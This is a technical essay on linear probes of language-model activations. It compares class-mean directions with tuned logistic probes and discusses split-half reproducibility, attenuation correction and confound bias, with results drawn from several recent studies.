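Correcting for correlations can help or hurt a probe, depending on how the activations scatter and how many labeled examples there are. Only tests on real activations can show which effect is larger. Gao and colleagues used such activations to compare RAPTOR, their logistic probe with a tuned penalty, with a class-mean probe. RAPTOR scored 7.15 percentage points higher averaged over all layers, and 3.96 points higher at the best layer.

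### Six models and six datasets

Gao and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). The datasets cover the sentiment of film reviews (STSA), true and false statements about cities (Cities), general claims (Common), factual statements (CounterFact), hate speech (HateXplain) and sarcastic headlines (Sarcasm). They took the last-token activation at every layer and randomly split each dataset five times, with 64% for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing.

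The reported accuracies indicate roughly how much data was used to build each probe. On Cities, they differ by multiples of 1/15 of a percentage point, which is consistent with averaging over five test sets of 300 statements. On Common, CounterFact and Sarcasm, they differ by multiples of 1/60 of a point, which implies test sets of 1,200. That leaves about 1,200 examples to build each Cities probe and 4,800 to build each probe for the other three datasets.

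RAPTOR tries 100 penalty strengths, keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy and refits on the training and validation examples together. A second logistic probe uses a fixed, weak penalty. The class-mean probe, which the paper calls CAA, puts its threshold at the midpoint. The table gives each probe's accuracy at the layer that did best in validation, averaged over the six models, and RAPTOR's lead over the class-mean probe.

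| Dataset | Class-mean | Logistic, fixed penalty | Logistic, tuned penalty | Lead at best layer | Lead averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| STSA | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Common | 69.9% | 67.1% | 73.4% | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| CounterFact | 79.8% | 80.0% | 84.3% | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Sarcasm | 86.7% | 91.7% | 92.6% | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| HateXplain | 69.9% | 70.2% | 76.1% | 6.2 | 8.7 |

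The overall lead is much larger than the variation between splits. For each model, the average over the six datasets had a standard deviation of at most half a point across splits.

On Sarcasm, the tuned probe cut the error rate from the class-mean probe's 13.3% to 7.4%. On Cities, its lead nearly disappeared at the best layer, and the class-mean probe was slightly more accurate in two of the six models. This is partly because the class-mean probe was already 98.8% accurate, which left little room for improvement. If accuracy is $\Phi(z)$, as in the Gaussian model, the tuned probe's $z$ on Sarcasm is about 1.3 times the class-mean probe's. The same ratio on Cities would raise accuracy by only one percentage point. The measured increase in $z$ on Cities was smaller, about 9%, but that estimate is based on two to four errors per test set.

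The choice of layer matters more for class means than for the tuned probe. Average accuracy rises by 8 points from the typical layer to the best one with class means, and by less than 5 with the tuned probe. Fixing the layer in advance therefore risks a larger loss of accuracy with class means.

Random splits can also distort a ranking when examples share a subject. Gao and colleagues repeated the CounterFact test, keeping all statements about each subject in the same split. RAPTOR's lead over xRFM, a nonlinear probe, fell from 1.9 points to zero. RAPTOR still reached 85.8%, so it did not depend on having seen the subjects in training. Gao and colleagues left the class-mean probe out of this test, so the gap between it and the other probes could be different on new subjects.

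### Where the tuned probe's advantage comes from

It would be easy to credit the whole gap to correlations between coordinates, but the two probes differ in other ways as well.

One is scale. RAPTOR divides each coordinate by its standard deviation $s_j$ before fitting and converts the weights back afterwards. With a very heavy penalty, the fitted weights are proportional to $\hat\delta_j/s_j$, so the weights on the original activations are proportional to

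$$\frac{\hat\delta_j}{s_j^2}.$$

This is almost the independence rule from the last section, which ignores correlations. It can still perform much better than the class-mean direction if some coordinates vary much more than others. The benchmark's class-mean probe uses the raw activations, so it doesn't correct for those differences in variance.

Logistic regression also fits its own threshold, while the class-mean probe uses the midpoint between the two means, which is a poor choice if one class is more spread out than the other. The benchmark doesn't include a class-mean probe on standardised activations with a fitted threshold, which would show how much of the gap comes from correlations.

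At the best layer, the logistic probe with a fixed penalty beat class means by only 0.9 points on average, so tuning the penalty accounts for about three quarters of RAPTOR's lead over class means. On Common, the fixed-penalty probe was worse than class means in all six models.

From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the number of dimensions rises from 2,048 to 5,120. On HateXplain, the tuned probe's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.9%, but the fixed-penalty probe's fell from 71.3% to 68.3%. The larger model seems to have made the concept easier to decode while giving a weakly penalised probe more dimensions in which to fit noise.

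### Separable data and the ratio of examples to dimensions

Gao and colleagues checked how often a linear rule could separate the training examples perfectly. In a 28-layer model, a support vector machine did so in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. The number of separable layers ranged from 22 on CounterFact to all 28 on Sarcasm.

This is probably not strong evidence that the concepts are linear. Two of the benchmark's models have activations of 3,072 and 3,584 numbers. If the check used the same training sets as the benchmark, it had about 3,840 examples for three of the datasets. By Cover's theorem, a linear rule could almost certainly separate that many points in general position even if their labels were random. The failures may have more to do with the software or the data. Some fits gave convergence warnings, and prompts that end in the same token can have nearly identical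 activations in early layers.

The result does matter for fitting, because logistic regression needs a penalty when the training data are separable.

The paper also reports that accuracy follows $N/d$, the ratio of total examples to dimensions. The test covered two models, three datasets and two layers, with six training-set sizes for each combination. Gao and colleagues compared the measured accuracies with a formula from their theory and found a median rank correlation of 0.86.

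Most theories would probably pass this test. 

The number of dimensions, $d$, stayed fixed within each combination, so a correlation with $N/d$ is the same as a correlation with $N$. Nearly any probe improves with more examples, and testing the ratio itself would require varying $d$ too. The formula also uses several quantities taken from the data it predicts. Each correlation is the best one over a range of penalties.

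### What the theory predicts

The theory assumes that an activation has $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates and that the label's probability depends on the activation's projection onto a fixed "teacher" direction. If $t$ is that projection, scaled to variance 1, the label is positive with probability $1/(1+e^{-\kappa t})$. A large $\kappa$ makes the labels nearly deterministic.

Gao and colleagues let $N$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio. The fitted weights have a part of length $a$ along the teacher direction and a part of length $b$ at right angles to it. Both lengths settle at values that depend only on $N/d$, $\kappa$ and the penalty. Writing $m = a/b$, the cosine with the teacher direction and the cosine between probes from two separate samples are

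$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+m^2}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{m^2}{1+m^2}.$$

Accuracy also rises with $m$. In this idealised setting, the penalty that gives the most accurate probe therefore gives the most stable one too.

The theory leaves out correlated coordinates, so it can't explain an advantage that comes from correcting for them. It does contain another advantage for logistic regression. Let $\bar v$ be the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability that an example is positive. This is at most 1/4, and it is small when the labels are easy to predict. When examples far outnumber dimensions, standard large-sample formulas give these values of $m^2$:

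| How the data arise | Class-mean | Logistic without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher direction determines the label | $4\kappa^2\bar v^2 N/d$ | $\kappa^2\bar v N/d$ |
| Two Gaussian classes, no correlations | $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 N/(4d)$ | $\lVert\delta\rVert^2\bar v N/d$ |

In the teacher model, the logistic probe needs only $4\bar v$ times as many examples as the class-mean probe to reach the same cosine, which is about 60% as many if the best possible accuracy is 78% and about a sixth as many if it is 94.5%. With two Gaussian classes, the class-mean probe needs fewer examples, by almost the same factors. Neither setting has correlations, so the ranking depends on whether the activations look more like two round clusters or like one cloud cut by a boundary. Tuning the logistic probe's penalty hedges between these cases, because a heavy penalty moves the probe towards class means.

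### Stability when a fifth of the data is missing

Besides accuracy, a direction's stability across training samples is a reason to prefer it. To measure stability, Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times at every layer of three models, leaving out a random 20% of the training and validation examples each time. They then averaged the absolute cosines between the resulting directions.

The class-mean direction was the most stable. After averaging over layers, its median stability score across 18 combinations of model and dataset was 0.99, compared with 0.90 for the tuned logistic probe and 0.81 for the fixed-penalty one. At their most stable layers, all three had medians that rounded to 1.00.

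These scores are too high as estimates of how well separate samples would agree, because any two refits share most of their data. For the class-mean direction we can work out by how much. Let $r$ be the expected squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the true difference, for a direction built from all the examples. Two refits on random 80% subsets then have a cosine of about

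$$\frac{1+r}{1+1.25\,r}.$$

If the two classes had identical distributions, $r$ would be infinite and the refits would still have a cosine of 0.80. A score of 0.99 implies a cosine of about 0.96 between directions from two separate samples of the full size. The lowest class-mean score, 0.93 on CounterFact, implies a cosine of about 0.70. The overlap also inflates the logistic scores, though this formula doesn't apply to them.

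Class means were more stable than the tuned probe but less accurate, which can't happen in the theory, where stability and accuracy rise together. Correlations and unequal variances are a natural explanation, because they allow the class-mean direction to be stable without being the best classifier.

### A test with 144 examples per concept

RAPTOR's datasets are large for this field. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on far fewer labels, for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training texts. The test set added harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

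The class-mean probe had an average AUROC of 0.942 and the logistic probe 0.940, a difference that was not statistically significant. The class-mean probe did better at two of the four layers tested, tied at one and did worse at the other.

Several features of the test could hide a gap like the one in RAPTOR's benchmark. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a badly placed midpoint does not lower it. The probes were also trained on every token of each text, which gave them many more than 144 activations, although tokens from one text are far from independent. Many of the concepts were also easy to detect from vocabulary, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

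The two directions differed much more when Wu and colleagues used them for steering. A language model rated the outputs from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. Class-mean directions averaged 0.239 and logistic ones 0.098, so the directions were not equivalent even though their detection scores were equal. Neither steered well compared with asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894.

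### When the test data change

The comparisons so far mostly test probes on data like those used to build them. A probe that relies on correlations can lose more accuracy when the data change. In the two-dimensional example, the corrected probe uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first. Suppose we build both probes on data with a correlation of 0.8 and then test them on data with a different correlation.

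| Correlation in the test data | Class-mean accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 84% | 78% |
| −0.8 | 84% | 72% |

The class-mean probe doesn't use the second coordinate here, so the change doesn't affect it. The corrected probe still performs better than the class-mean probe until the correlation has halved.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for example, the first digit of Bob's answers is one too high. They built probes from Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A good probe would pick out the correct answer even though the model's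 output was wrong.

Class means recovered 69% of the AUROC gap between a floor of 0.53, for a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and a ceiling of 0.87, for a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Logistic regression recovered 68% and the covariance-corrected probe 60%.

The near tie hides a pattern. Class means did better than logistic regression on all five arithmetic datasets, by as much as 17 percentage points on subtraction. Logistic regression did better on sentiment, textual inference, science questions and whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere. (On the other two datasets in the average, the floor and ceiling were too close for a useful comparison.)

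Mallen and colleagues found that class means generalised better than logistic regression from easy questions to hard ones, but not from Alice to Bob. The two probes tied when the models were fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights, but logistic regression led by 63% to 57% when all the weights were trained.

They suggest that the class-mean direction $\delta$ may be robust because it has a positive dot product with every direction $w$ that separates the classes. The dot product is positive because $w\cdot\delta$ is the difference between the two classes' average scores along $w$. Moving an activation along any such $w$ therefore raises its class-mean score. This property doesn't guarantee high accuracy, which is consistent with the mixed results.

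Mallen and colleagues used a fixed penalty for their logistic probe. In RAPTOR's benchmark, a fixed penalty removed most of logistic regression's advantage even without a change in the data, so a tuned probe might have done better here. Giving the probe more information did help. When they appended each possible answer to the question and used both activations, logistic regression recovered 75% of the gap and class means recovered 72%.

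The hallucination tests by Beaglehole and colleagues produced a much sharper reversal. When they reused each method's direction on the more general set, logistic regression's score fell from 93% to 71%, while linear regression's fell from 92% to 79%. A method that flagged almost nothing scored 67% on the general set, only 4 points below logistic regression.

With two classes and no penalty, linear regression gives the same direction as the covariance-corrected probe, so correcting for covariance can't be the whole reason that logistic regression did so badly. The experiment is evidence that a ranking can reverse when the data change, but it had no class-mean probe, so it isn't evidence that class means would have done better.

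### Choosing between them

With a thousand or more labels, a logistic probe with a tuned penalty is a better choice than class means for detecting a property in new data from the same source, especially when the coordinates are correlated or have very different variances. An untuned logistic probe is much weaker and can be worse than class means.

Fitting more than the class means may gain nothing with around a hundred labels. Class means are a sensible default when there are only a handful, because that is too few to tune a penalty reliably. Qu's mixed results for covariance correction on text embeddings suggest that this is not a general rule.

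Class means are also preferable when the direction must stay the same across refits, for instance because other experiments will reuse it. Neither method is reliably better on data that differ from the training examples. Accuracy on a small labelled sample of the new data is a better guide than accuracy on the old data.

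## Accurate probes whose directions disagree

A probe can classify new examples well even when a second sample would give a quite different direction. Test accuracy doesn't reveal this. RAPTOR's refitting test could also miss it, because the refits shared most of their examples. Split-half agreement is a stricter check, because the two directions it compares share no examples.

### From two halves to the full sample

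Split-half agreement is the cosine between the class-mean directions computed from two random halves of the data, usually averaged over many splits. Averaging reduces the variation that comes from how the data are divided, but not the variation that comes from which examples were sampled, because every split uses the same examples.

Let $u$ be the population direction, scaled to length one, and suppose that each half-sample direction has cosine $c$ with it. Scaled to length one, the two directions are

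$$\hat u_1 = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;g_1, \qquad \hat u_2 = c\,u + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;g_2,$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are unit vectors at right angles to $u$ that point wherever the sampling error happens to fall. The cosine between the two directions is

$$\hat u_1\cdot\hat u_2 = c^2 + (1-c^2)\,g_1\cdot g_2.$$

If the errors are independent, $g_1\cdot g_2$ averages zero, so the cosine between the two halves' directions is about $c^2$. A cosine of 0.81 between them means that each has a cosine of 0.9 with the population direction.

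In the 4,096-dimensional example, this makes agreement look much worse than accuracy.

| Examples per class in each half | Cosine with the population direction | Agreement between halves | Accuracy of each half's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 72% |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 92% |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 97% |

With 500 examples per class in each half, both probes are right 92% of the time, although their directions are 60 degrees apart.

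Researchers usually go on to use the direction from all the examples, which is better than either half. Let $q$ be the squared length of the noise in a half-sample direction divided by the squared length of the true difference. The agreement between halves is then $r = 1/(1+q)$. Using all the examples halves $q$, so two separate samples of the full size would agree at

$$R = \frac{1}{1+q/2} = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

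This is the Spearman–Brown correction, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. The full-sample direction has a cosine of about $\sqrt R$ with the population direction. For a sample $k$ times as large as each half, the formula becomes $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) report enough data in *From Stories to Features* to test this formula. They had language models write stories that contrast 1,036 concepts with their opposites, then computed a class-mean direction for each concept in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. With eight stories on each side, the median AUROC on new stories was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, but directions for the same concept from separate samples had a median cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. For samples 16 times as large, with 128 stories on each side, the formula predicts a median cosine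 of 0.91 to 0.93, the same range they measured.

With 500 stories on each side, the agreement was 0.994 to 0.995, higher than the 0.98 or so that the formula predicts. The larger samples paired each story with one from the other side that had the same setting and characters, while the smaller samples drew the two sides independently. If this was the only difference, the pairing removed about three quarters of the squared noise.

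Concepts with a higher AUROC at eight stories still tended to have directions that settled faster, with a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.82. The pairs "truthfulness vs lying", "loyalty vs betrayal" and "egoism vs altruism" were among the slowest 5% to settle in all three models. Directions generally took longer to settle when the two sets of stories used similar words.

Other properties need far fewer examples. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, split 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts into halves and measured agreements of 0.979 to 0.994 at six layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The formula predicted each value to within 0.001, using only the distance between the class means, the total variance and the number of prompts.

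### Sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba

Said and colleagues compared agreement with accuracy on the 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages that native speakers wrote in each language. They tested three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama, using either the last token's activations or the average over all tokens.

They used 10 of the 25 topics to choose a layer and measured agreement on the other 15. Each split divided those 15 into groups of seven and eight topics, or 28 and 32 pairs. Choosing the layer on separate topics matters because the layer with the highest agreement on one set of topics probably got that result partly by chance.

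They also trained a logistic probe at the chosen layer on the 40 selection pairs and tested it on the 120 messages in the evaluation pairs. The table gives the split-half agreement of the last-token class-mean directions, with the logistic probe's accuracy in brackets.

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 (98.3%) | 0.703 (76.7%) | 0.101 (62.5%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 (100%) | 0.762 (80.8%) | 0.399 (68.3%) |
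| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 (99.2%) | 0.598 (80.8%) | 0.185 (62.5%) |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 (96.7%) | 0.589 (86.7%) | 0.329 (74.2%) |

The most extreme case is Gemma 4 E2B on Yoruba. The probe classified 75 of the 120 messages correctly, with a 95% interval of 54% to 72%, so sentiment was decodable. But the class-mean directions from the two halves were nearly at right angles, and the interval for their agreement, −0.10 to 0.30, includes zero.

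The Spearman–Brown correction raises the agreement from 0.101 to 0.18 for all 60 evaluation pairs, which implies a cosine of about 0.43 with the population direction. Reaching an agreement of 0.9 would take roughly 2,400 pairs, about 80 times as many as in each half. It would take about 600 at the upper end of the interval, and no number would be enough at the lower end. For the English direction in Gemma 4 E4B, only about 40 pairs are needed.

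Probes beat chance in all 23 cases in which a layer met the selection rules, counting both ways of reading the activations. Accuracy and agreement both fell from English to Hausa to Yoruba, as they would if the two kinds of message were closer together in the models' activations for Hausa and Yoruba than for English. The results show that a probe can beat chance where the direction is barely reproducible, but not that accuracy and agreement are unrelated. The comparison is also indirect, because accuracy and agreement come from different methods and different training examples.

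Said and colleagues divided the topics between selection and evaluation in 20 different ways. English ranked first, Hausa second and Yoruba third in all 77 comparisons with a usable layer for each language, but these comparisons reuse the same messages, so they don't amount to 77 replications. The individual values varied widely, ranging from −0.12 to 0.28 for Gemma 4 E2B on Yoruba. With activations averaged over all tokens, the ranking held in 56 of 65 comparisons.

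The ranking also follows tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, which is about 1.1 for English, 1.8 to 2.0 for Hausa and 2.6 to 2.9 for Yoruba. Said and colleagues don't claim that fertility causes the differences. Three languages are too few to tell, and the languages differ in grammar and in how much of each was in the models' training data.

Logistic weights were even less reproducible. Said and colleagues trained a logistic probe on each half, converted its weights back to the original coordinates and compared the two sets. The class-mean directions agreed more in all 23 cases, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 17 of them. For Gemma 4 E2B on English, the agreement was 0.86 for class means and 0.52 for logistic weights. On Yoruba, the values were 0.11 and −0.02. The comparison favours class means somewhat, because Said and colleagues chose the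 layers by how well the class-mean directions agreed and fixed the logistic penalty in advance.

### A reproducible direction for sentence length

High agreement doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept. The clearest example is AfroLlama on Yoruba, with activations averaged over all tokens. At layer 2, agreement between the two halves of the selection topics was 0.943, higher than any value in the table.

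Said and colleagues also built a direction for sentence length. They averaged the two activations in each pair, then subtracted the mean for shorter pairs from the mean for longer ones. At layer 2, this length direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with the supposed sentiment direction. This could happen if annoyed messages were usually longer than pleased ones, or the reverse. Both halves of the data would then contain the same difference in length, so splitting the data could not reveal it.

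They therefore accepted a layer only if the cosine between the two directions was below 0.15. No layer passed for this combination of model, language and reading method, which left 23 of the 24 cases. Varying the limit between 0.10 and 0.25 changed the chosen layer, or whether any layer qualified, in eight of the 24.

The study also can't distinguish the effect of a topic from the effect of its writer, because three native speakers per language wrote separate blocks of topics. A random split of topics will often put messages by the same writer in both halves, which could make the agreement higher than it would be with new writers. The study covers only one kind of sentiment contrast. Its intervals are approximate and don't account for the choice of layer.

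### What noise does to comparisons between concepts

Researchers also use cosines to ask whether a model represents two concepts separately. Suppose the population directions for concepts A and B have cosine $s$, and the estimated directions have cosines $c_A$ and $c_B$ with their own targets. If the errors are independent of each other and at right angles to both targets, the expected cosine between the estimates is about

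$$c_A\,c_B\,s.$$

The direction for Yoruba sentiment in Gemma 4 E2B had an estimated cosine of 0.43 with its target. If the directions for two concepts were estimated equally well and had a true cosine of 0.6, the estimates would have a cosine of about $0.43 \times 0.43 \times 0.6 = 0.11$. They would be 84 degrees apart, while the true directions are 53 degrees apart. Even two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of only 0.18. A nearly right angle between two noisy directions is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the concepts separately.

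Said and colleagues computed two Yoruba directions, one from native writing and one from human translations of the English messages. In Gemma 4 E2B, the cosine between them was 0.058. Both directions were so noisy that the cosine would have been only about 0.082 even if the underlying directions were identical, so the low value doesn't show that they are unrelated.

A cosine near zero is more informative when both estimates are reliable. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same reasoning to correlations between models. The study measured how much irrelevant context changed eight models' success on each question and tested whether the same questions were affected in different models. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the corrected reliability was at least 0.75 for every model, so a true correlation of 0.6 between two models would have appeared as 0.45 or more. Noise therefore could not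 explain the observed correlations, which were near zero.

### Correcting for attenuation

The shrinkage of cosines and correlations by noise is called attenuation. To correct for it, we divide the observed value by the value that a perfect match would be expected to give:

$$s \approx \frac{\cos(\hat w_A,\hat w_B)}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}.$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are how closely the directions from two separate full-sized samples would agree for each concept. If the observed cosine compares directions from half-samples, the uncorrected $r_A$ and $r_B$ replace $R_A$ and $R_B$.

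In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) computed emotion directions for Moshi, a speech model, by subtracting the mean activation on neutral recordings from the mean on emotional ones. The recordings came from ten speakers, and Kuli compared the directions from one half of the speakers with those from the other half. The two directions for anger had a cosine of 0.65. Anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60, which on its own suggests a fairly large difference. If the two directions for surprise also have a cosine of about 0.65, correcting for estimation error raises the cosine between anger and surprise to 0.60/0.65, or 0.92, which means the two emotions have nearly the same direction.

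A logistic probe at the same layer still told angry from surprised recordings with 87.5% accuracy, for speakers it was not trained on. This is possible because both directions are measured from neutral speech, and two emotions can differ from neutral in nearly the same way yet differ enough from each other for a probe to separate them.

In other cases the correction changes almost nothing. Scherbakov and colleagues used two language models to write their stories and computed separate directions from each set. Directions from one set classified the other set's stories with a median AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998, but the two sets' directions had a cosine of only about 0.87. Each direction used about 500 stories per side, and at that sample size repeated estimates of a direction have a cosine above 0.99. The corrected cosine is therefore about 0.88, so more stories from the same two models would not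 remove the disagreement.

The correction depends on strong assumptions. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) states that the split-half method for repeated brain recordings assumes every recording contains exactly the same signal, plus independent noise with the same variance. For class-mean directions, this means both halves must come from the same source and their errors must be unrelated. The correction also assumes that the errors for concept A are unrelated to those for concept B.

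The correction works badly when agreement is low. Dividing by 0.18 multiplies the error in the observed cosine by more than five, and the 0.18 is itself uncertain. If the measured agreement is negative, the correction is undefined. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recommends always reporting the uncorrected value too, and treats a corrected value above 1 as a sign that the assumptions have failed.

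### Shared examples raise the cosine

Shared errors make two directions look more similar. This often happens when researchers subtract the mean of the same neutral examples from every concept's mean, because any error in the neutral mean enters every concept direction with the same sign.

Suppose concepts A and B and the neutral set each have $n$ examples with total variance $T$. The shared error then adds $T/n$ to the dot product of the two directions, and the noise in each direction has squared length $2T/n$. If the examples of both concepts had the same distribution as the neutral ones, the cosine between the two directions would therefore be about 0.5. With a neutral set one-tenth the size of the others, it would be about 0.91.

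The next table uses the 4,096-dimensional example, with 50 examples of each concept and 50 neutral ones for each comparison.

| True cosine | Observed, separate neutral examples | Observed, same neutral examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

Even identical concepts look unrelated when their directions are computed with separate neutral examples, but sharing the neutral examples makes unrelated concepts look moderately similar. The attenuation correction would exaggerate this false similarity, since it can only increase the size of a cosine. It is better to split the neutral examples too, and compare concept A's direction from one half of the data with concept B's from the other.

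A shared baseline can also raise cosines without sampling error. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) computed directions for 136 mathematical concepts by subtracting a single baseline set of texts, and the mean cosine between concepts was 0.68 to 0.84. Much of this came from a component that all the concepts shared, such as the general difference between mathematical and non-mathematical writing. Subtracting the average over all the concepts instead brought the mean cosine to about zero. This isn't evidence of separate representations either, because vectors that sum to zero must have cosines that roughly cancel.

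Two directions can also share estimation errors when one set of texts is derived from the other. Said and colleagues translated the native Hausa and Yoruba messages into English and back, then compared the resulting directions with the originals. In all 15 comparisons, the observed cosine exceeded the value expected for a perfect match. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E2B, it was 0.89, compared with an expected 0.81. The translated messages kept the topics and many of the quirks of the originals, so the errors in the two directions were far from independent.

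Kuli's experiment shows how hard it can be to separate the two biases. The cosines between emotions were about a third lower when the compared directions had no speakers in common than when every direction used all ten speakers. Kuli attributes the difference to speaker identity. But the directions without shared speakers were also each computed from five speakers instead of ten, and the extra noise would lower the cosines even if sharing speakers had no effect.

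Computing two directions from the same examples can help show whether a model has changed. Varshney computed a direction for refusal from 89 harmful and 89 harmless prompts, then repeated the calculation on copies of the model whose weights had been rounded to save memory. With 8-bit weights, the new direction had a cosine of 0.9999 with the original. This is higher than the 0.98 between directions computed from separate halves of the prompts in one model, because the original and new directions contained nearly the same sampling error.

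With 4-bit weights, the cosine was 0.965. The split-half agreement within the 4-bit model was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across splits, and Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated. The evidence for rotation is stronger than this comparison suggests, because the 0.965 comes from directions computed from all the prompts, while each split-half direction used only half of them. The Spearman–Brown correction adjusts for this difference and raises the agreement from 0.980 to 0.990.

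## Errors that more examples do not remove

With more examples, the estimate converges to the average difference between the two sets of texts, including any differences unrelated to the intended concept. Two halves of a dataset can therefore give almost the same direction and both miss the concept, as happened with sentence length in the Yoruba messages.

### Sampling error and bias

The estimated direction is the sum of three parts:

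$$\hat w = \Delta s\,\theta_t + \sum_j \Delta f_j\,\theta_j + e.$$

The first two parts, the average shifts due to the intended concept and to the confounds, make up the population direction. The third is the sampling error. Its expected squared length is proportional to $1/n$, but the shifts due to the confounds, which are the bias, don't depend on $n$.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that truth in ordinary writing is confounded with style, topic and how often a statement occurs.

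Adding a confound to the 4,096-dimensional example shows the two kinds of error together. The intended shift still has length 4, and the confound adds a shift of length 3 at right angles to it. The total shift has length 5, so the population direction has a cosine of 4/5 with the intended one. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on data where the confound shift has the same length but the opposite direction.

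| Examples per class | Cosine between two separate samples | Cosine with the intended direction | Accuracy, same source | Accuracy, confound reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 82% | 60% |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 97% | 71% |
| 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 99% | 75% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.80 | 99% | 76% |

Above about 900 examples per class, the bias is larger than the sampling error. Results on both of the usual checks keep improving as examples are added, but the estimated direction stays at least 37 degrees from the intended one. As in the two-dimensional example, the confound also raises accuracy on data from the same source, here above the 97.7% that the intended direction would reach.

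### A correctness direction from 50 questions

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations can be used to identify correct answers that its output misses. In all five models tested, selecting answers to science questions with a class-mean direction was more accurate than using the model's output, by 10 to 32 percentage points.

But their scoring method put the output at a disadvantage. Each answer's score was its average log-probability per token given the question, so the options never appeared together in the model's input. A baseline that let the model choose among all the options could narrow or reverse the gap, and testing on more examples would not reveal this.

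The study also contains a clear case of bias. The researchers took 50 science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark and recorded the last-token activation for each question with its correct answer, with each wrong answer and with no answer. They scaled every activation to length one and computed two directions, one from no answer to the correct answer and one from the wrong answers to the correct answer. For each new question, they chose the option with the highest score out of four.

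They also computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the length of the average difference divided by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate across questions.

| Model | Ratio, from no answer | Accuracy | Ratio, from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.4 | 26.1% | 8.1 | 44.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49.4 | 35.1% | 9.0 | 61.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.2 | 27.6% | 10.1 | 66.5% |

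Guessing would get 25%. The direction from no answer had a ratio three to five times as high and was barely better than guessing in two of the models.

Adding any answer to a question shifts the activation by some vector $a$, and a correct answer shifts it further by $c$. The difference between a correct answer and no answer is therefore $a + c$, which is mostly $a$. The ratio is high because $a$ is very consistent, but all four options contain $a$, so it doesn't help choose between them. Subtracting the activations for wrong answers instead cancels $a$.

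### Were 50 questions enough?

Pure noise can produce a high ratio, so the high ratio Armstrong and colleagues found with 50 questions does not support their claim that 50 are enough. If the differences for $N$ questions have expected value zero and coordinate $j$ has standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the expected squared length of their average is $\sum_j\sigma_j^2/N$. Dividing by the square of the mean standard deviation gives at least $d/N$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, with equality when all the $\sigma_j$ are the same. Noise alone therefore gives a ratio of about $\sqrt{d/N}$ or more.

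For 50 questions this is 6.4 in Llama, 5.5 in Qwen and 6.8 in Gemma. The measured ratios of 8.1, 9.0 and 10.1 are higher, so the directions do contain some signal, but much of their length is noise. Removing the noise gives an upper limit on the cosine with the population direction:

$$\cos(\hat w,\delta) \lesssim \sqrt{1 - \frac{d/N}{\text{ratio}^2}}.$$

The limits are 0.61 for Llama, 0.79 for Qwen and 0.74 for Gemma.

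The other argument for using 50 questions was that 100 did no better. Accuracy stayed at 60.6% in Qwen and went from 67.8% to 65.6% in Gemma. With 500 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so a modest gain could easily go unnoticed. The direction was probably still improving. If all coordinates vary equally, doubling the sample would raise Gemma's cosine from about 0.73 to 0.84. The ratio should also fall, because noise lengthens the average and a larger sample reduces that noise. It did fall slightly in Gemma, which Armstrong and colleagues attributed to borderline questions.

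A logistic probe trained on the same 50 questions came within 2.1 points of the class-mean direction in every test. This is some evidence that the mean captures all the information available from 50 questions, but not the confirmation that Armstrong and colleagues took it to be. Both methods had the same 200 activations in at least 1,536 dimensions, so the same shortage of data could have limited both, and both had access to any confound in the answers.

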